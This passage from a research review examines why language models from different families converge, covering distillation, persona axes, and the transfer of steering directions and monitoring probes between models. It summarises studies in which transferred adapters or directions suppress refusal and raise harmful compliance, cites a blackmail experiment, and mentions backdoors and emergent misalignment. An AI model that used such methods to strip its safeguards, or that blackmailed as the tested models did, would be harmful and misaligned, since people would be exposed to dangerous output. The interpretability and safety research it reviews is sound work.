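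These accusations come from competitors and from a government with an interest in the matter, and the advisory contains at least one error. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. The agencies may also have relied on the companies' own reports, in which case the advisory adds less evidence than it appears to. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China responded by threatening countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese models. Large-scale distillation still seems very likely, given how detailed the accusations are, but it is unclear how much it changed the finished models.

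Distillation also happens between American companies. In court in April 2026, Elon Musk admitted that his company xAI, which makes Grok, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). His admission is stronger evidence than an accusation, because he had no obvious reason to invent it.

These links affect how to read the blackmail experiment, in which GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 had almost identical rates. If Grok and DeepSeek learned partly from GPT's answers, the three results are weaker evidence than three independent ones. But distillation may not have caused the match. Musk's admission, as reported, doesn't identify the Grok models involved, and the two highest rates came from Claude and Gemini, for which there is no such admission or accusation. The self-reference experiment compared GPT, Claude and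 Gemini, so distillation is a less natural explanation there than it would be for a comparison of Claude with Kimi.

Distillation could explain why models agree in writing style, in how they solve problems and in some odd habits. The agencies list creative writing, question answering and written-out reasoning among the things DeepSeek extracted. Reasoning may matter most, because it can teach a model the steps as well as the answer. But habits don't transfer reliably. Training on Gemma's answers passed on a habit of blackmail to Nemotron but not to Qwen. The failed transfers of owls and letter-counting also suggest that a student from another family doesn't normally acquire the teacher's internal coordinates. Distillation should therefore make two models' outputs agree more readily than their internal processes.

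### Similar post-training and text about AI

Companies use broadly similar post-training methods to turn pretrained models into assistants, such as training on example conversations and on people's ratings of answers. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in post-trained models, and that using a different architecture did not seem to weaken it much. These results suggest that post-training adds to the agreement between models, but the analysis was preliminary and doesn't identify which part is responsible. Contractors who write or rate answers for several companies could also carry the same preferences from one to another, but none of these measurements separates their influence from that of the methods.

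Post-training is the most natural explanation for agreement in tone, refusals and disclaimers, such as the near-identical denials of consciousness from six of the seven models in the self-reference experiment. However, similar methods can leave large differences. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 prompts to 18 models and had Claude Opus 4.1 judge the answers. In a personality scheme with 16 types, 16 of the models fell into two neighbouring types, both matter-of-fact and decisive. But the larger models' scores for resisting a user's false statements ranged from 0.25 for Grok-4 to a perfect 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and a Llama model.

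This is weak evidence, because an AI system did most of the study and Claude graded itself as well as the other models. Using one judge could also make the personalities look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues found that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy, so a judge is not independent of the families it compares either.

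The last possible source of agreement between families is text about AI. Novels, news stories and forum posts describe machines that resist being shut down or discover that they are conscious, and every company's pretraining data probably contains many of them. A model predicting how an AI would behave in a given situation could draw on these stories. They would produce agreement mainly in the behaviours that attract most attention, such as blackmail and claims of inner experience, and would hardly affect chess or school arithmetic. I find this plausible only where the test scenarios resemble familiar stories, and the results so far don't isolate the effect. One way to test it would be to repeat the blackmail scenario with the model playing a human employee who faces dismissal. If the models blackmailed just as often, stories about AI would explain little of the original result.

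### Could common data be the cause of a shared mechanism?

Of these channels, common data may be the reason for a shared mechanism rather than an alternative to one. Two models that learn to predict the same text may arrive at the same solution. Kim and colleagues suggest something like this when they point to evidence that different models' internal representations are similar and offer it as a possible explanation for the correlated errors.

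Common data doesn't guarantee a common mechanism, though. The small models that tracked shuffled objects sometimes learned different methods when only the order of their training examples differed. Most of the subliminal transfer between two Pythia models also disappeared when they were trained on the same text in a different order. Similar mistakes don't guarantee a common mechanism either, because a popular misconception can produce the same mistake in very different models. Goel and colleagues cite an argument that mistakes can stand in for mechanisms because models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. That premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

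Tieman and Markou try to get closer to the process with a file compressor. If *C* is the compressed size of a text, the distance between answers *x* and *y* is

[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

where *xy* is the two answers joined together. Suppose they compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If the joined text takes 520 bytes, the distance is 0.24, and if it takes 800, the distance is 0.80. The researchers then remove the part of the distance that they can predict from the same answers with their characters scrambled, which leaves the part due to order. Pairs with more distant answers to 100 open-ended prompts shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with a modest average correlation of −0.216. Differences in meaning predicted no such reduction once this distance was held fixed.

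So the way two models write gives some indication of where they will fail together, even on unrelated questions. The researchers accept that comparing their writing can't identify the computation inside a model. The compressor may mostly detect habits of phrasing and layout that the models learned from similar training.

Other observations would distinguish better between common data that merely supplies the same answers and common data that has produced the same internal structure:

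| Observation | If the data only supplies the same answers | If the data has produced the same structure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented material that appears in no training text | Unusual mistakes stop coinciding | Unusual mistakes still coincide |
| Removing a topic from one model's training text | Agreement on that topic largely disappears | Some agreement survives, because the structure also comes from other text |
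| Deleting or rewording parts of a prompt | Answers often shift in different ways | Answers shift in the same way |
| Changing corresponding activations in both models | The behaviour may change in only one model | The behaviour changes in the same way in both |

The first and third tests need only black-box access, but neither is decisive, because any competent reader will handle some invented material in the same way, and two different mechanisms can respond alike to a small change of wording. The second requires retraining a model, so it is affordable only for small ones. The fourth comes closest to testing the mechanism, and researchers can already try it on open models.

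## What does a prompt change inside a model, and is the change alike across families?

Researchers have to know which activations correspond between two models before they can change them. A useful first step is to give one model the same text under two prompts and compare the activations.

### The same text under two prompts

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) compares the activations that different prompts produce in three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also take images. In one test, the language models read 1,920 short stories twice, once with a question about each story's topic and once with a question about its emotion. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. The two prompts produced almost the same activations in the early layers, and the difference grew fairly steadily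 with depth. In the late layers, the emotion question also moved the activations for stories with the same emotion closer together.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then asked how complicated a rule they needed to turn the activations under one prompt into those under the other. The rule had to be the same for every story, and they tested it on stories they hadn't used to fit it. If *a* and *b* are a story's activations under the two prompts and *f* is the rule, the share of the change that the rule recovers is

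1 − Σ|*b* − *f*(*a*)|² / Σ|*b* − *a*|²

They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before:

| Rule | What it can do | How much it adds to the share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Move every activation by the same amount | Most |
| Rotation with even scaling | Also turn or mirror the whole set and resize it | Third most |
| Scaling by axis | Also stretch each axis separately | Little |
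| General linear mixing | Make each new entry a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus a constant | Second most |
| Nonlinear | Apply a small neural network | Little |

Much of what a prompt does at this position resembles steering along one fixed direction. This order held for every type of prompt pair, including pairs whose first prompt was unrelated to the text.

A shift can't explain why the stories regroup, though, because it moves them all by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Rotation and uniform scaling don't change which stories are closest together either. Scaling each axis separately helped somewhat, but general linear mixing was the first rule to come close to reproducing the grouping that the second prompt produces. The nonlinear rule improved on it only a little.

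To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers ran a model with the first prompt, replaced the activation at one layer with the rule's output, and let the model continue. A shift alone changed the answers considerably, and the richer rules brought them closer to those expected under the second prompt. In one example, the researchers gave an image model a photo and asked about the capital of France, and it answered "Paris". In the second prompt, they asked how many people were in the photo. After a shift, every published answer was "two", regardless of the photo. After rotation and scaling, five of the seven published answers matched those the model gave when the researchers inserted its real activation from the counting prompt. The shift alone seems to have made the model count people, but not correctly for each photo.

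In the early layers, the change in OPT was less of a shift and more of a rotation or a mixture than in Llama or Qwen. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that OPT encodes prompts in a more distributed way. But OPT was the only one of the three language models without instruction training, and it received its prompts in a different format, so the difference may have little to do with model family.

Even identical results would have shown only that the models needed equally complicated rules. Llama and Qwen could both respond to the emotion question mostly with a shift, but in unrelated directions. To compare the directions, researchers need something every model can represent, such as a list of characters to play.

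### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including *consultant*, *teenager*, *ghost* and *hive*. They used five system prompts per role and asked every role the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses by how fully they expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't express it. They averaged the middle-layer activations over every token of the remaining responses, separately for full and partial performances of each role, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

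To find the main ways in which these vectors differ, the researchers used principal component analysis. This method subtracts the average vector from each one, then looks for the direction along which the results are most spread out. If *x*<sub>i</sub> are the vectors after the subtraction, the first component is the direction *v* of length 1 that maximises

Σ (*v* · *x*<sub>i</sub>)²

The second component is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on.

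For example, suppose that vectors have only two entries and four roles lie at these points: *evaluator* (3, 3), *ghost* (−3, −3), *teenager* (1, −1) and *hive* (−1, 1). Their squared distances from the centre add up to 40. The first component runs along the diagonal from *ghost* to *evaluator*, which accounts for 36 of the 40, or 90% of the variance. The other diagonal explains the remaining 10%. A role's loading is the cosine similarity between its vector and the component. On the first component, *evaluator* has a loading of 1, *ghost* −1, and the other two 0.

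In Lu and colleagues' study, explaining 70% of the variance among roles took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These numbers are small for vectors with thousands of entries, although Llama's is nearly five times Gemma's. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) similarly found that the eight persona vectors in each model spanned the equivalent of only 1.85 to 3.74 independent directions. Lu and colleagues' numbers are probably small partly because they averaged over answers to different questions, which removes most of the variation between those answers.

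Because the models have different internal coordinates, Lu and colleagues compared the loadings instead of the components themselves. If two models order the roles in the same way along a component, their loadings correlate strongly:

| Component | Qwen with Llama | Gemma with each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to 0 |

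In all three models, the first component runs from characters such as *bard* and *ghost* to ones such as *evaluator* and *consultant*. Each model's default assistant persona lies almost at the *consultant* end, even though the researchers didn't include it in the analysis. The second component runs from *hive* and *swarm* to *teenager* and *amateur* in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it runs from informal roles such as *chef* to systematic ones such as *theorist*.

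The low correlations may exaggerate the differences between models. If two components explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can swap or blend them, so Gemma's third component might match a mixture of Llama's third and fourth. Gemma also looked like less of an outlier when the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as *calm* and *flippant*, instead of roles. Every pair of models then had a correlation of at least 0.70 on each of the first three components.

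### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for fully played roles. This axis points in much the same direction as the first component (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer). They steered each model along its own axis while it played an assistant-like role, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked it questions such as "What is your name?"

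Without steering, the models typically said they were an AI acting in that role. When the researchers steered them away from the assistant end, all three more often claimed to be someone else, but the characters differed. Qwen mostly claimed to be human and made up a past, such as a childhood in São Paulo for an economist. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama took on human and nonhuman characters equally often. With very strong steering, all three could produce mystical, theatrical prose.

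The researchers also used 1,100 prompts that told the models to play characters who would help with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these prompts, depending on the model. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced this rate significantly. In Qwen and Llama, preventing activations from falling below a set point on the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

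This is good evidence that each model has a direction with a similar function, but weaker evidence about the steps that follow. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) interpret persona directions as gateways to behaviour that a model has already learned. If so, the families could have similar gateways to different behaviour, which would fit the different characters that Qwen and Gemma adopted.

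The axis may also help explain the claims of experience discussed earlier. In long conversations with simulated users, all three open models stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included demands to describe what an experience was like. Berg and colleagues' self-referential prompt makes a similar demand, so GPT, Claude and Gemini may plausibly have moved along such an axis in response to it. But nobody measured this in those models, and the drift in the open models has another possible explanation. The researchers averaged activations over the model's reply, so a mystical reply could produce a low reading whatever process led to it.

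### Similar text or similar processing?

The role vectors have the same weakness, because they average over what each model wrote. A model playing a ghost will probably write about darkness and the dead, while a model playing a reviewer will write careful assessments. Any model that can tell these texts apart might give the roles similar loadings. In that case, a correlation of 0.92 would mean only that the three models write and read similar text.

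Lu and colleagues took responses written by the chat version of Gemma and ran them through the base model, the version before assistant training. The first three components of the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and the two vectors for each role had a similarity above 0.99. The researchers concluded that these components probably come from pretraining. But both versions processed the same text, so the match would also be expected if the text largely determines the vectors. The 0.99 figure is particularly hard to interpret without knowing how similar the vectors for different roles were.

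A second experiment gives better evidence that the axis comes from pretraining, because it tested whether the axis changes what base models write. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 along the axes from the chat versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about religious callings. If each family's axis comes from pretraining, overlapping web text could explain why the axes look alike.

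In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model writes a response under a neutral prompt, then reads it twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the same speaker as cautious. The response is identical both times, so the difference in activations must come from the prompt. The researchers found four directions for this difference in each of four subject areas, including code and sport. The overlap between areas averaged 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

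Random directions are a weak baseline, so comparing persona directions with writing style is more useful. The persona directions overlapped only 0.182 with directions for style and 0.097 with directions for topic, which suggests that a persona prompt changes more than the wording of the reply. The same method could be applied to Lu and colleagues' three models by having all three read one fixed set of neutral answers after each role prompt. If the loadings on the first component still correlated at about 0.9, similar text would no longer be a good explanation for the correlation.

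*From Stories to Features* (2026) compares three models over a much wider range of concepts by measuring how close each concept's vector is to every other's. The patterns were so similar that the researchers consider one model a fair substitute for the other two on broad questions about which concepts cluster together. They attribute the similarity to the contrasts in the stories they used to extract the vectors, not to a particular model, layer or prompt format. The stories may supply much of the structure, which would make it less surprising that three capable models represent it similarly.

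The role components also accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on 18,777 ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns the content and syntax of the response. The steering tests show that a small part of the variance can still have a large effect on behaviour. But even if personas matched perfectly across models, most of the variance in the models' activations would remain uncompared.

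### Does a direction keep its meaning within one model?

Asking whether Llama and Qwen share a direction for some property makes little sense unless each has a direction that works across different tasks. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* with false claims that sounded more or less authoritative. They might tell the model that grass is "definitely" purple, or that this is an "unverified rumor", and then ask for the colour of grass. Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer about 90% of the time in the first case and 14% in the second.

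The researchers found a direction for authority by subtracting the model's average activation for low-authority prompts from its average for high-authority ones. They used only true claims, so the direction couldn't just encode a choice between the prompt and the model's own knowledge. They then took pairs of prompts that made the same false claim and swapped the components of their activations along this direction at eight layers, leaving everything else unchanged. The swaps closed 68% of the gap in behaviour in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

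These percentages look larger than the effect of a typical swap because they add the effects of swapping in both directions, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. An average swap moved Qwen about a third of the way towards a complete exchange, and OLMo only 15%. Still, the same procedure found a direction with some natural influence on behaviour in three families.

The authority direction that Shih and colleagues learned from colours was mostly specific to colours, and it worked much less well on another subject even in the same model. When they asked Qwen what objects are made of, the colour direction closed only 9% of the gap, against 57% for a direction learned from materials. For colours, the materials direction closed 21% of the gap, against 74% for the colour direction.

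The amount of authority carried over from colours to materials better than the direction did. Inserting values from the colour prompts along the *materials* direction closed 68% of the gap for materials. Average values worked at least as well as values from individual prompts, so a high or low setting in the right place was apparently enough.

A direction can also distinguish prompts well but have little effect on the model's answers. In a test with facts about countries and US states, a direction learned on one subject separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly on the other. Swapping activations along that direction at any one layer changed the rate of false answers by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the prompt's wording changed it by 45 to 49 points. The researchers changed only one layer at a time, so the effect may have been spread over several.

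A few directions can control a behaviour without representing the property the researchers had in mind. With four directions instead of one, the average effect of a swap in Qwen rose from 33% to 84% of the gap on new questions about colours. But when the researchers shuffled the authority labels before choosing the directions, the result was at least as good in 66 of 99 attempts.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found a similar problem when they changed only the wording of a prompt. They asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write a few lines before its verdict. At each token before the verdict, they measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no" and trained a linear readout to predict them from the activations. Within one version of the prompt, the predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.93 to 0.96. When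 readouts trained only on other versions were tested on a reworded one, the correlation was about 0.38 to 0.44.

A readout trained on all the versions together worked well again. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the versions share information but not a single set of coordinates. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the combined readout is a single direction that works for every version, although it may just be the sum of several directions that each work for one version. Either way, the researchers couldn't find the combined direction without examples of the new wording.

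Rewording caused less trouble in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiment, where rules fitted to paraphrases of the emotion question worked almost as well in Llama as rules fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. The change that sets the task may be more stable than the position of a particular answer, but the two studies used different models and measurements.

A single direction may also be too few to describe a persona. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, trained a classifier to detect a persona from a model's activations, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. This gave several directions for each persona. Weakening them all had very different effects in two families. A frustrated persona became 12% weaker in Llama3-8B and 53% weaker in Qwen2.5-7B,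 while a persona that answers in Chinese became 44% weaker in Llama and only 8% weaker in Qwen. Some of the difference may come from using layer 20 in both models, which is relatively deeper in Qwen, with 28 layers, than in Llama, with 32.

These results make a failure to transfer between families harder to interpret. If the colour direction fails in Llama, Llama and Qwen could represent authority differently, or the direction could have lacked generality even in Qwen. A fair test would first measure how well the direction works on new tasks and wordings in the original model, then compare its performance in the other family with that baseline.

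## Can a direction found in one family steer another?

Llama 3.1 8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-7B uses 3,584, so a direction found in Llama can't be added directly to Qwen's activations. Directions can fail to transfer even when the lengths match. Llama 2 7B also uses 4,096 numbers, and in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added Llama 2's directions for seven behaviours directly to Llama 3.1's activations. The probability of the intended answer ended up between 48% and 55% for every behaviour, which is close to chance. The same positions evidently represent different things in the two models.

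Researchers have to translate a direction found in one model family before they can use it to steer another, which requires activations from both models. These experiments test whether open families share internal structure, and are not examples of black-box transfer.

### Two ways to translate

The most direct method is a linear map. The researcher runs both models on the same texts and stacks their activations into two tables, *X*<sub>s</sub> for the source and *X*<sub>t</sub> for the target, with one row per text. Least squares then finds the table of coefficients *T* that minimises |*X*<sub>t</sub> − *X*<sub>s</sub>*T*|². If *v* is a direction in the source, *vT* is its translation into the target.

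This can go wrong in a way that makes transfer look almost perfect. A steering direction is usually the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts, so it is a weighted sum of the rows, *v*<sub>s</sub> = *wX*<sub>s</sub>. When there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation, *T* can normally fit every text exactly, so that *X*<sub>s</sub>*T* = *X*<sub>t</sub>. If the researcher fits the map on the same texts that define the direction, then

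*v*<sub>s</sub>*T* = *wX*<sub>s</sub>*T* = *wX*<sub>t</sub> = *v*<sub>t</sub>

and the translated direction is just the target's own. The result would be the same if the source's activations were random numbers.

Anchor coordinates involve no fitting. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced the idea of describing an activation by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of texts, the anchors. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains, cosines depend only on angles, so it doesn't matter how each model has oriented its axes. Suppose model A uses two numbers per activation and model B uses three:

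| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint (anchor) | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Recipe (anchor) | (0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Thank-you note (anchor) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |
| New text | (3, 4) | (0, 8, 6) |

In both models, the new text's similarities to the three anchors are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6. A classifier that takes these three numbers as input will work equally well on either model.

Suppose a third model is like A but doubles the first number in every activation. The new text becomes (6, 4), and its similarities change to 0.83, 0.55 and −0.83. The stretch therefore changes the anchor coordinates, even though a linear map could undo it. This makes a match in anchor coordinates stronger evidence of shared structure than a good linear fit, but a mismatch is weaker evidence against shared structure than a poor linear fit.

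### Ten behaviours in five families

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) uses 300 anchors to compare Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Gemma 2. It covers ten "behavioural axes": refusal, maths, scientific reasoning, factual questions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity, sentiment, emotion, gender bias and racial bias. For each axis, Kim and Han computed a direction *v* in each model from the last token's activation at one layer, using 100 positive and 100 negative prompts.

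They also recorded each model's activations for the anchors, subtracted the average, scaled each result to length 1 and stacked them in a table *Â*. The anchor coordinates of a direction are then

*u* = *Âv* / |*v*|

which is a list of 300 numbers whatever the model. Averaging *u* over several source models gives a shared direction *c*. To steer a new model, they turn *c* back into a direction of the right length:

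*v*<sub>new</sub> = *Â*<sub>new</sub><sup>T</sup>*c*

This adds up the new model's anchor activations, each weighted by its entry in *c*. It doesn't exactly reverse the projection. If we leave out the subtraction in the toy example, the coordinates (0.6, 0.8, −0.6) give model B the direction (0, 0.8, 1.2), but they came from (0, 0.8, 0.6). The last number doubles because two of the three anchors lie along that axis.

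Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of +0.79 in anchor coordinates. Refusal was among the most consistent, at 0.87 to 0.94, and scientific reasoning was the least consistent, at 0.41 to 0.72. Gemma's average similarity to the other four was only +0.19. Its maths direction agreed fairly well with theirs (about 0.62), but its directions for science and factual questions had slightly negative similarity to theirs.

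Kim and Han then trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of some models and tested them on a model left out of training. In the four similar families, the classifiers told positive from negative prompts with an average AUROC of 0.95. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Another classifier, which chose among ten behaviours, was right 83% of the time. On Gemma, the AUROC fell to 0.74 and the ten-way accuracy to 16%.

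For the main steering test, they built a shared refusal direction from the other four models and added it to Mistral's activations, or subtracted it, at a strength of 5. They measured refusal as the percentage of responses that a safety classifier called safe:

| Test prompts | Subtracted | No steering | Added | Random direction added | Mistral's own direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 64 | 81 | 86 | 82 | 89 |
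| JailbreakBench | 22 | 33 | 65 | 47 | 54 |
| XSTest | 54 | 86 | 100 | 88 | 94 |

Kim and Han's largest reported effect, a rise of 0.46 (46 points), is the difference between subtracting and adding the direction on XSTest. Compared with no steering, the rise is only 14 points. The JailbreakBench result is more impressive, because adding the shared direction raised refusal by 32 points, compared with 14 for a random direction and 21 for Mistral's own. For sentiment and emotion, the shared direction moved Mistral the right way, but slightly less than half as far as Mistral's own direction did.

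The safety classifier measures refusal only loosely, because a garbled or evasive answer would also count as safe. Steering at this strength also damages the model. A random direction cut Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 64% to about 14%. But this damage probably doesn't explain most of the refusal results, because random directions changed those much less.

### Behaviours or kinds of text?

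For each model, Kim and Han picked the layer that gave the highest agreement between families, which probably inflates the figure of +0.79. To do this, they used labelled examples from every model, including the one they later treated as new. But the choice of layer made little difference to detection. Using a layer five-eighths of the way through every model gave an average AUROC of 0.907 across all five families, within 0.003 of the result with the chosen layers.

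It is less clear that the directions represent behaviours. Four of the ten contrast two different datasets. For toxicity, the positive examples are toxic online comments and the negative ones are news articles, so a direction that only separates comments from news would score very well. The direction for factual questions contrasts exam questions with an opinion survey. Even the refusal direction only contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them.

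The ten-way test has the same problem, because eight of the behaviours each have their own dataset. The other two, gender and racial bias, come from the same benchmark. On Mistral, the classifier recognised 100% of the gender examples and 1% of the racial ones, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise datasets.

Behaviours whose positive and negative examples come from the same source give better evidence. In the four similar families, the average AUROC was 0.77 for telling anger from joy, 0.88 for sentiment and at least 0.95 for refusal, sycophancy and the two kinds of bias. These scores are well above chance, so differences between datasets can't explain all of the agreement.

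The anchors also make the steering result less surprising. Eighty of the 300 are safety prompts, some from the same benchmark as one of the refusal tests, although no prompt appears in both sets. Harmful anchors presumably get high weights in the shared refusal direction and harmless ones get low weights. If so, *v*<sub>new</sub> is roughly Mistral's own average activation for harmful anchors minus its average for the rest. In effect, the other families' data would label the anchors as harmful or harmless, and the direction itself would come from Mistral's activations. This requires the models to group texts in similar ways, but they needn't have the same mechanism for refusing.

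Gemma's low scores are equally hard to interpret. Classifiers trained on Gemma alone separated positive from negative prompts in Mistral with an average AUROC of 0.92, so the two models must have a good deal in common. Gemma 2 may stretch some of its coordinates in a way that anchors can't correct, as the third toy model does. A linear map fitted on unrelated text would help check this.

### Maps fitted on other text

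In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts that defined the direction. The datasets had between 128 and 1,000 examples, fewer than the number of values in one of their main models' activations, so the map should largely reproduce the target model's own direction. That would explain why translated directions for harmfulness worked about as well as the targets' own, producing harmful answers to 88% to 98% of requests, compared with 88% to 100%. It may also be why a direction from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters made the 7-billion-parameter version give harmful answers at least 86% of the time, although the small model itself never did so more than 54% of the time.

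They also ran a fairer test, in which they fitted the map on texts about a different concept. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 32% to 94%, depending on the pair of models, compared with 0% to 4% without steering. The effects were large both from Llama to Qwen and from Qwen to Llama.

Other concepts transferred less reliably. Huang and colleagues count 17 failures in 216 cases, but their published scores contain only 108 comparisons with the unsteered model. The translated direction moved the score the wrong way in 22 of these, though many of the shifts were small. Sixteen of the 22 were among the 42 comparisons that scored freely written answers, and four were among the 42 that scored choices between two given answers. A translated direction can apparently change which answer a model prefers without changing much of what it writes.

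Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) fitted the maps in *Command-V* on 1,030 general prompts with no special connection to the behaviours they wanted to transfer. They transferred an adapter rather than a fixed direction. An adapter is a small trained component that reads a model's activation and computes a change to it. They mapped the recipient's activation into the donor's coordinates, computed the adapter's change there, and mapped the change back.

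Adapters that suppress refusal transferred best between families. Most recipient models originally complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests. With an adapter from Qwen2.5-7B, other models complied with an average of 41% on one test set and 47% on another. Transfer was generally stronger within a family, and no adapter had much effect on Gemma 2 2B. Adapters that strengthen refusal or encourage reasoning transferred less well between dissimilar models, perhaps because disabling a safeguard takes less precision than adding a skill.

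Transfers had side effects even within the Llama family. An adapter moved from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion one cut successful attacks from 37% to 20%, compared with 29% when the larger model was trained directly. An adapter moved from the larger model to the smaller one also reduced successful attacks, but the smaller model then refused 14% of harmless requests, up from 3%. After some reasoning transfers, models answered in the wrong language or produced nothing useful.

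*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) reports success using more elaborate maps with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, both for transferring refusal directions and for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The method learns a separate map for each pair of models, and some of the maps are autoencoders, networks that can represent more complex relationships than a linear map can. Success with a more flexible map is weaker evidence that the models were already alike, because the map may have compensated for more of the differences between them.

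### Different sizes of one family

Much of the evidence that steering directions transfer between models comes from models of different sizes in the same family, where transfer is less surprising. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), for example, transfers steering directions between sizes of Llama 3 and between sizes of GPT-2.

Even between models of the same family, internal representations match only partly. In model stitching, one model processes a text up to a middle layer, a map translates its activations into those of another model, and the second model completes the computation. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that stitching GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium raised the larger model's prediction error by 11%, and stitching Gemma 2 2B to 9B raised it by 39%. Directions that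 make Gemma answer in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Master Key Hypothesis* that capabilities correspond to directions in a low-dimensional space, and that a linear map can carry these directions from one model to another. They get a direction for step-by-step reasoning by comparing a model's activations with and without a prompt that asks for it. To transfer this direction to another model, they find the few directions along which each model's activations vary most, fit a linear map between the spaces these directions span, and apply it to the reasoning direction.

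Moving the direction from Qwen1.5-14B to Qwen1.5-7B raised the smaller model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 9.2% to 56.0% without a prompt asking it to reason. Asking it to reason gave 64.4%. In Gemma 2 2B, a direction from the 9B model raised accuracy only from 5.8% to 9.5%, and asking for reasoning raised it only to 13.3%. The direction seems to work much like the prompt it came from, by bringing out what the target model can already do.

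The reasoning direction may not carry much information about how to reason. A model that normally answers at once could gain a lot from anything that makes it write out its working first, and the steered models did write longer answers. The main experiments also test transfer between model sizes rather than families. Balasubramanian and colleagues report consistent gains from moving the direction between families, but describe these experiments as preliminary.

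### Moving a probe

A probe only reads a property from the activations, so transferring one between models is an easier test than steering. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on one model and applied them unchanged to others. They joined the activations from all layers into one vector and used its angles to 300 or 600 anchors as coordinates, so they didn't need to match layers between models. Ordinary probes transferred between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored at chance, even though the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions.

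Anchored probes did much better. The researchers chose each source probe by how well it worked on the other available models, without using labels from the target. On average, the borrowed probes kept at least 85% of the advantage over chance that a target's own probe had. For example, from the first 128 tokens of a maths solution, a borrowed probe predicted whether the solution would be correct with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the target's own probe.

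The same maths probes scored only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79, so the model contained information that the other models' probes failed to detect. On a test of common misconceptions, every probe trained on another model scored near chance on Llama 3.2 3B, whose own probe worked well. Transfer to Gemma 3 12B worked well on quiz questions (0.94), so transfer to Gemma is not always poor.

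Like the role vectors, these probes may partly reflect the text itself. A probe that had learned to recognise hard maths problems would do fairly well on any model that has difficulty with the same problems. Comparing the borrowed probes with a classifier given only the text would show how much the probes add.

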